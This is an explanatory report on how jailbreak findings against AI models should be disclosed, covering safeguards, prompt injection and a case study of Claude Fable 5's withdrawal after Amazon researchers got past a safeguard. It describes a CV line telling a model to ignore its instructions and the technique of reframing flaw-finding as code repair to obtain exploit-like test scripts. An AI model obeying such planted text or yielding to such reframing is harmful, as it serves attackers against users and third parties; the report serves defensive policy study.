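# Who should act on jailbreak findings: providers, security teams, researchers and governments

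## What a jailbreak is and how software flaws are normally disclosed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a generative AI model that makes it produce output its safeguards should have blocked, such as instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a computer. Academics, security professionals and hobbyists regularly find jailbreaks in models they did not build, and then have to decide whom to tell, how much to say and whether to publish.

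Software companies and security researchers argued over the same questions about ordinary security flaws some time ago, and their answer was coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and the public learns of it after it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Much of the current argument over jailbreaks is about how far this practice should apply to AI models.

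### How providers block harmful output

A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes how providers usually train a model. They first train it on a huge quantity of raw internet text, then on sample answers and people's rankings of competing answers. This later stage includes refusal training, which makes the model likely to decline certain requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge it learned from the raw text, and a jailbreak gets the model to reveal it in a way that refusal training did not prevent. Some jailbreaks put a request in a form that refusal training never covered but the model can still process. Others exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse.

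Most large providers add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets the classifiers on its Claude models to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and accepts the annoyance to users so that fewer harmful requests get through. Classifiers make an attacker's job harder because a jailbreak has to get past the classifier as well as the model. However, NIST warns that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, which would reduce the added protection.

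Access controls limit who can use a model and on what terms. A provider can check identities, cap queries, or restrict its riskiest product to a short list of customers. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. A jailbreak works from inside an account and can't open one that the provider has refused to grant, so these controls mostly affect who can try a jailbreak and how often.

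The last safeguard is monitoring, in which the provider logs what users do, looks for patterns of misuse, and warns or bans the people responsible. A jailbreak that gets past both the refusal training and the classifiers still leaves a record, and the failed attempts before it leave a longer one. The provider can use these records to cut off someone who keeps coming back, but it cannot retrieve an answer the person has already copied.

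Providers combine these measures because each of them can fail. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth and describes safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a picture safety engineers often use, slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. In a disclosure, "the jailbreak works" can therefore mean several things. The researcher may have got past the model's refusals but been blocked by the classifier, or got past both and lost the account an hour later.

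All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. Some providers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can then run a copy without a classifier, an account or monitoring. The only safeguard that remains in the copy is the refusal training, and NIST notes that users who hold the weights can remove it with further training. They therefore often have little reason to jailbreak such a model.

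### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks work on far more kinds of request than others. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, gets the model to give prohibited answers. His example is "Do Anything Now", a text that circulated soon after ChatGPT launched. Users could attach it to almost any request, whether about hacking, chemical weapons or sex, and the model would answer. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours.

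Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak slightly differently, as one technique that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A method that allowed every kind of cyberattack but nothing in biology would seem to qualify. CNAS would put the same method in the middle of a three-step scale, below one that works across several fields. Anthropic also recognises a milder case than a narrow harmful jailbreak, in which a user gets past a classifier but obtains only an answer from the safety margin, which the provider had blocked out of caution and which was probably harmless. These distinctions matter when a company and a government disagree about how alarming a finding is, as happened over Fable 5.

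### Prompt injection and false answers

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that turns a model against the person using it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has taken control of the recruiter's tool without having direct access to it.

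Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one stream of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to limit the damage a hijacked model can do.

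In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in the CV case, which specialists call indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. These terms are not used consistently. NIST classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks" and uses "direct prompt injection" for related attacks in which the user's text overrides the application developer's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The confusion matters to anyone sorting reports, because prompt injection harms the provider's own customers and looks much more like a conventional security flaw.

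Content safety is also distinct from reliability. A model fails at content safety when it gives a competent but harmful answer to a request it should have declined. Inventing a court case or misstating a drug dose to a patient who asked in good faith is a reliability failure, because the output is false. The second International AI Safety Report, summarised by Inside Privacy (2026), treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate kinds of risk, and companies need different specialists for each.

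Reports of both still tend to go to the same inboxes. The person reporting has seen only an answer the model should not have given, and usually can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the provider never had one for that case. Some reports also belong to both categories. For example, a jailbroken model may confidently give a recipe for a poison that would not work, and someone has to check the recipe before deciding how much the jailbreak matters.

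### The parties

The names for the roles in disclosure come mostly from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists a finder, who discovers the flaw; a reporter, who passes it on and is often the same person; a vendor, who makes the product; a deployer, who has to install the fix; and a coordinator, who helps the others work together. One organisation can hold several of these roles, and CERT/CC has held all five at one time or another.

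With AI models, the finder is often an independent researcher: an academic, security professional or hobbyist who tests a model without working for its provider. The provider takes the vendor's role. A deployer is an organisation that builds the provider's model into its own product or work, such as a bank with a customer chatbot. Providers and larger deployers employ security teams, who read incoming reports, try to reproduce the findings and pass them to engineers who could make changes. A coordinator is a neutral body that receives a report, informs every affected party and arranges publication.

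Governments have several roles. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute test providers' models before release, so they find jailbreaks as well as hear about them. Governments also write the laws that protect researchers or put them at legal risk, and they can restrict a product.

### How coordinated disclosure works

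Suppose a researcher discovers that a common home router lets a stranger log in without a password. She writes privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. If she cannot find a contact address, or nobody replies, she can ask a coordinator to take over. CERT/CC advises companies to presume that people who report flaws mean well, since someone who takes the trouble to write probably wants the problem fixed.

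The manufacturer's security team then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, whether somebody has already reported it, and how urgent it is compared with the rest of the queue. Coordinators also triage reports, and CERT/CC warns in *An Overview of the Coordination Process* that it may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the staff.

While the engineers work, the parties observe an embargo, an agreed period during which they keep the flaw from the public. CERT/CC will still share details early with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, which can include rival vendors, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure. A leak becomes more likely as more people know and the weeks pass, and another researcher may find the same flaw independently. If criminals are already using the flaw, CERT/CC treats that as a strong reason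 to publish sooner.

The manufacturer eventually produces a patch, and the researcher confirms that it works. An advisory follows, which is a public notice describing the flaw and what owners should do about it. The manufacturer, the researcher and the coordinator may each publish one. CERT/CC calls its advisories Vulnerability Notes, and under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* a vendor that disputes the finding can have its statement published alongside the note.

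The advisory normally carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets a hospital's IT department, the company that sells its virus scanner and a newspaper know they are referring to the same flaw. Many vendors can assign numbers for their own products. CERT/CC prefers that they do, and assigns one itself when no affected vendor can or will. The record then goes to the central CVE list and from there to the US National Vulnerability Database, where anyone can look it up. The list already includes prompt injection flaws in AI products. For example, CVE-2025-32711 covers a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email make the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft patched it in May 2025, and researchers at Aim Labs disclosed it the following month.

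A severity score usually accompanies the number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses a short questionnaire to produce a score from 0 to 10. Some questions cover how hard the attack is: whether it works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to click on something. The rest cover damage to the system's confidentiality (who can read its data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether it keeps running). A score of 9 or above counts as critical, and many organisations rely largely on the score to decide what to patch first.

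After that, the router's owners have to install the patch, which they may do slowly or never. CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process in which each participant keeps asking what to do and "who else needs to know what, and when", until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

### The compromise behind it

People have argued over whether to publish security weaknesses since at least the nineteenth century, when locksmiths debated whether to discuss the defects of locks outside the trade. For software, the turning point came on 2 November 1988, when a self-spreading program called the Morris worm began spreading across the early internet. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that it affected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected machines within hours. Nobody had the job of organising a response, so officials at DARPA, the US defence research agency, recommended a team that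 could work around the clock. According to Communications of the ACM, the Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November. It became CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosure ever since, according to its own *CERT Guide to CVD*.

Even with a coordinator, people disagreed about when to publish. Many vendors wanted flaws to stay private until they had a fix ready, however long that took. Supporters of full disclosure posted all the details immediately, often to a mailing list called Bugtraq. They reasoned that customers cannot demand a fix for a flaw they have never heard of, and that attackers may already know about it. Vendors replied that early publication gives attack methods to people who could never have developed them themselves.

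CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise on Bugtraq in October of that year. It would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a flaw. The policy prevented vendors from delaying disclosure indefinitely and warned the public without supplying a ready-made attack.

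CERT/CC still keeps its 45-day deadline, which can be shortened for active attacks or extended for problems that are unusually hard to repair. It says this is already a tough deadline for a large organisation. It will not wait for a patch before publishing because, it says, people who find flaws feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act if they have no trustworthy route to publication. This is a practical argument about how researchers behave and does not depend on a general right to know.

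Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Finders and vendors can agree to wait longer in hard cases, as with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors, which their finders kept private for seven months. Vendors at first called the practice "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible, and Microsoft later asked people to drop the phrase. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* also prefers "coordinated", and stresses that the reporter and the project have to work together.

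### Programmes, payment and legal protection

A company that wants reports of flaws can open a disclosure programme, which is a published channel and set of rules for reporting them. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. Netscape ran an early one for its web browser in 1995, and many companies now hire a platform such as HackerOne to run theirs. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy in force by December 2027.

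Looking for flaws can resemble an attack, and in many countries it may be a crime. Safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or account bans. A company's promise binds only that company, and generally covers only testing within its published rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime statute, but a later administration could reverse that policy, and state prosecutors need not follow it. A French law passed in 2016 protects people who report a flaw only to the national cybersecurity agency, so it would not seem to cover a researcher who also tells a journalist.

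Some bounties come with a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the researcher promises to keep the finding secret. This can make a temporary embargo indefinite, and critics say that companies use such agreements to hide embarrassing flaws. CERT/CC advises people who report flaws to consider the legal implications before they submit anything.

### Where jailbreaks differ

The router flaw worked every time, but a jailbreak often works only some of the time, because a model typically picks each word partly by chance and may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. A security team that tries a reported jailbreak five times and gets five refusals has therefore learned less than it would from five failed logins. If a jailbreak succeeds once in a hundred tries and each try is independent, someone who makes a hundred tries has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success,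 unless the provider notices and closes the account. Claims about fixes are also statistical, whereas a router company could just say that the login page was fixed. Responding to one report in June 2026, Anthropic announced that it now blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and said that the few remaining answers lacked the detail to help an attacker.

Fixing a jailbreak is also different from fixing a router. The router's engineers can find the faulty line of code and change it, but a language model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The provider has to train the model further, or train or adjust a classifier. Either approach moves a blurry boundary between requests that get an answer and requests that do not. CNAS points out that a model learns this boundary from examples and that no model generalises from them perfectly,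 so a reworded version of the jailbreak may still get through. Moving the boundary also blocks some innocent requests. Specialists dispute how much protection such fixes provide. Distributing a fix is easier for the provider than for the router company, because the provider can update a model on its own servers for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install anything.

A jailbreak found in one company's model may also work on a rival's model that shares no code with it. NIST calls such attacks "transferable" and notes that people can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public, where they can inspect everything, and then use it against a closed one. Software flaws can also affect many companies when those companies have built the same component into their products. CERT/CC has long experience with such cases, but the coordinator can in principle trace who uses the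 component. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one company's model cannot tell how many other companies ought to hear about it without testing all their models. If the first company fixes its model and publishes, the others may learn of the problem at the same time as the public.

The last difference is who gets hurt. The router's owner is both the customer and the likely victim, and so has good reason to read the advisory and install the patch. The person who runs a jailbreak wants it to work, and the likely victim is someone else, perhaps the owner of a computer that the resulting code attacks. That owner may never have used the model and has no patch to install. Sometimes the victim is the business that deployed the model, as when a prankster gets a shop's chatbot to abuse customers, but these are not the cases that worry governments. CVSS suits jailbreaks poorly for the same reason.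 NIST had to add "misuse enablement" to its list of attackers' goals for generative AI, alongside the familiar attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. A jailbreak that extracts a weapon recipe but leaves the provider's servers running normally, with all their data intact, would score zero if only the effects on those servers were counted.

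## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every customer that Friday night. In between, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past one of the model's safeguards, Amazon told US officials, and the Commerce Department put the model under export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The people involved have given contradictory accounts of who told whom what.

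### Before the release

The Mythos line of models, which includes Fable 5, had worried officials since April. Anthropic considered the first version, Mythos Preview, too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Twelve companies, including Amazon, took part at first, and about 40 more joined. The administration later approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm once the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing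 for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The two sides had also disagreed over military contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (The Decoder) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 before this arrangement existed. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

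Anthropic says that government testers from the US and Britain, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It said at launch that it could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An administration official later held this admission against the company, telling Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026).

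### Thursday 11 June and Friday 12 June

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 within days of its release, but it is unclear whether they did so on their own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, the researchers were closer to government testers than to ordinary outside finders. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it does not share the details.

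Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the finding reached the government almost by accident. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models concerned him, including those from other companies. The Axios account, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, sounds more deliberate. It reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

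An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving further detail. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Ninety minutes is very little time to train and test a new classifier, so Anthropic could probably have complied only by removing them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models, but he did not persuade the officials.

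Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Lutnick required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

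The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to Reuters, his stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Harvard Law Review, in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, notes that he relied on a rule about such users in particular countries but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere, and did not explain which military uses he had in mind. It also doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt over the internet counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives its weights or code. One company filed a lawsuit on this ground on 23 June.

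Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. His letter was therefore useless as a vulnerability report, because the company's engineers could not have worked out from it what to fix.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and she describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5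 declined, but it complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps.

A test script of this kind can be close to an attack, because one way to check that a flaw is fixed is to try to exploit it. In *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that someone could develop the scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. She added that the researchers had discussed no new flaws in real software. Anthropic's summary is consistent with hers and mentions one case in which Fable 5 itself produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

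Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought it was the proof-of-concept code that had alarmed the White House. He told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such code into a complete autonomous attack (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

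Anthropic's main defence was that the researchers could have got everything they obtained elsewhere. It argued this on the night of the shutdown and published fuller retests on 30 June. Anthropic reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also reported that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and named eight of them: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

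Anthropic had a great deal at stake in these tests, but the result is plausible and fits what Moussouris and Morris said. It is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used flaws that were already on record or that they had planted, and Anthropic itself called the ones it reviewed "relatively simple". A strong model and a weak one will probably perform similarly on easy flaws. Someone would have to try the technique on harder code to find out whether it could get more out of Fable 5 than out of Haiku 4.5.

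### From the shutdown to the return

On Saturday 13 June David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had formerly run the administration's AI policy, gave the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed controls only after he refused. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

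Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand. A source familiar with the administration's thinking supported it, telling Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem. The models stayed online until the letter came, so Anthropic did not withdraw them when officials first asked. It is unclear whether the company also refused to work on the bypass, because the two anonymous sources contradict each other.

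On Sunday, a group of security professionals led by Stamos addressed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and 126 when SC Media counted, from security chiefs, company founders and researchers, including people at Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that any model must be able to judge whether code is insecure in order to write secure code, and that several other models could do what Fable 5 had done. They thought removing the best tools hurt defenders most. Not all of them favoured regulating AI, but they wanted any rules to be based on scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making, and to give companies appropriate time to fix problems.

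The signatories knew their field, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, and they introduced their description of it as their "understanding". Their letter is therefore better evidence of what security professionals think about such tools than of what Amazon found. Two other security specialists criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat. Zack Korman said that some of the letter's statements contradicted each other.

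Senior Anthropic engineers had meanwhile travelled to Washington, where they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended without an agreement by Tuesday. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and to develop a joint method for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. Amodei reportedly stayed in the background while his co-founder Tom Brown and the company's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, led the negotiations. This arrangement may have reduced friction.

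Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios, which saw his letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he allowed Mythos 5 to be released to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the less protected model returned first, to users the government had vetted.

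On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of what he called "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had promised the government, among other things, earlier access to future models, and had begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

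### What remains disputed

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy spoke to any officials. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), an article from the business site TheStreet, says Amazon told the government first. Neither article gives a source for this. TheStreet also says Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, a day after Jassy's reported conversation with Bessent, which it does not mention. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, so their version looks somewhat stronger. Three days before their article, another Fortune journalist, Kahn (2026), wrote in *'Fix this code'* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, and Anthropic gave no date in either of its public statements.

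The order of the calls may matter less than the time between them. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June. Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had at most about two days to respond before the matter reached the cabinet, whereas CERT/CC normally gives a software company 45 days.

There is also disagreement about the evidence. Amazon apparently gave officials a written report. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence, and that it had separately reviewed a report which it believed to be the basis of the order. Its engineers therefore had no confirmation that officials had acted on that report. Officials have described hours of conversation with the company that day, which is consistent with Anthropic's complaint that the government gave it no written evidence.

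It is also unclear what testing the government itself did before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him for the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called, and said that no other department had needed to approve the letter. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did say this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why officials thought the model was such an urgent danger, unless something else worried them.

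Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one source who said the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would fit Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence. It would also help explain why he restricted Mythos 5, since a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards hardly made that less protected model more dangerous. The jailbreak may have triggered an order that parts of the government already wanted.

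Moussouris disputes that there was a jailbreak. She calls the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting", because the researchers made the sort of request that defenders make every day, and argues that Anthropic could not stop the model from answering without making it worse at repairing software. But Fable 5 had refused to look for flaws when the researchers asked directly, and they got much the same information by asking for something else, which is how many jailbreaks work. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same method to find weaknesses in someone else's code.

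Anthropic took a position in between. It accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but placed the result in its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That classification is debatable even on Anthropic's own terms, because in the same post it gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which it treats as more worrying than one in the safety margin. There is little doubt about what the model did. Moussouris, Anthropic and Sacks disagree about what the safeguards were supposed to stop, and Amazon's researchers could not have settled that by testing the model more thoroughly.

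### What each party had to decide, and the steps they missed

Amazon's researchers had to decide whom to tell. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and supplied much of its computing power, so it could presumably reach the right engineers easily. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, could also reach the Treasury Secretary. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have given Anthropic time to respond before telling anyone else. It had a better reason to tell the government at once if officials had asked for its opinion. Either way, it is unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls.

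Anthropic judged the reported problem minor and kept Fable 5 available, as a software company would normally do with a minor flaw. But it had spent two months saying publicly that the underlying model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and officials were not inclined to accept its judgment that a flaw in those safeguards was trivial. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or paused access. A voluntary pause would have caused some embarrassment and lost the company a few days' business. It would also have set an expectation that providers withdraw a model whenever someone finds a narrow jailbreak, a standard that Anthropic said would essentially halt all new releases.

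Officials had to decide how much to check before acting and how much to restrict. They used export controls, which took the model away from American businesses as well as British hospitals. They could instead have asked Anthropic for a written assessment, or set a deadline that left time for a repair.

Several of the usual steps in disclosure were missing. Amazon, Anthropic and the government went through the report together only in the two weeks after the shutdown, whereas in a software case this triage would have come first. They had no agreed embargo, and the only known deadline was the 90 minutes on Friday. No neutral coordinator took part. Anthropic chose Moussouris, a leading expert on disclosure, as an outside reviewer. Her judgement was unlikely to settle anything, because only Anthropic had asked for it and, according to Axios, the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

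The parties also lacked an agreed way to grade the finding, so Anthropic could call it minor while Sacks called it serious. Customers received nothing like a software advisory and learned of the problem when Anthropic announced that their access was ending. On 30 June, three weeks after it first released the model, Anthropic announced a dedicated HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

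## The view that providers should fix jailbreaks and control disclosure

Only Anthropic could repair the Fable 5 bypass, although officials, investors and security experts all had opinions about it. Supporters of provider control reason from this that a jailbreak report has to reach the company that runs the model, no matter who hears of the jailbreak first. They would therefore send reports straight to the company and let it decide what the public learns and when.

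### What only a provider can do

Outsiders can suggest fixes to Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 but cannot make them. The company is also the only party that can count the legitimate requests a stricter classifier would wrongly block.

The provider also holds the usage logs, so it can search for earlier uses of a jailbreak and see what those users obtained. A researcher knows that a technique worked for her, but not whether other people have already found it. The logs help the provider judge how quickly to respond, since a jailbreak that criminals already use is more urgent than one that a single academic found after months of work.

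Even with this access, checking a report is difficult. Aaron Brown, a security engineer at Google, and Mark Jaycox, a policy lawyer there, reviewed the first year of the company's rewards for flaws in generative AI. Their *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) explains that two closely related models can answer the same request differently, and that a fault can vanish and return as the company adjusts a model. Sometimes, even with a well-written report and a clear screen recording, Google's staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the fault appears about once in a hundred attempts. An outside body that did not know which version of the model the researcher had used, or what hidden instructions it was running under, would probably do worse. If the provider cooperates, outsiders can still test a fix, as CAISI did with Fable 5's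 new safeguards.

The last argument for this view is that people who read about an unfixed jailbreak can use it but cannot repair the model. Anthropic took account of this in the severity scale it drafted after the Fable 5 shutdown. A technique scores highest for "discoverability" if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so researchers who publish a working jailbreak increase its severity on that scale.

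Critics of the providers accept much of this. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several providers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they say that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe because people could use it to extract dangerous information before the provider fixes it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

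These arguments strongly support telling the provider early and keeping the working method from the public until there is a fix. They offer weaker support for keeping the report from everyone except the provider, or for keeping it secret after the fix.

### Jailbreaks as content problems

Some providers treat a jailbreak as another way a model can give a bad answer, and handle it with ordinary complaints about content. Others treat the most dangerous jailbreaks as confidential findings and pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, depending on the jailbreak.

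Google has explained the content approach most fully. It began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. By December 2024 it had received more than 140 reports of other kinds of flaw and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six of those reports led a product team to make a change.

Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for the exclusion. Jailbreaks "typically impact a user's own session", which makes it hard to assess what they do to users. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible".

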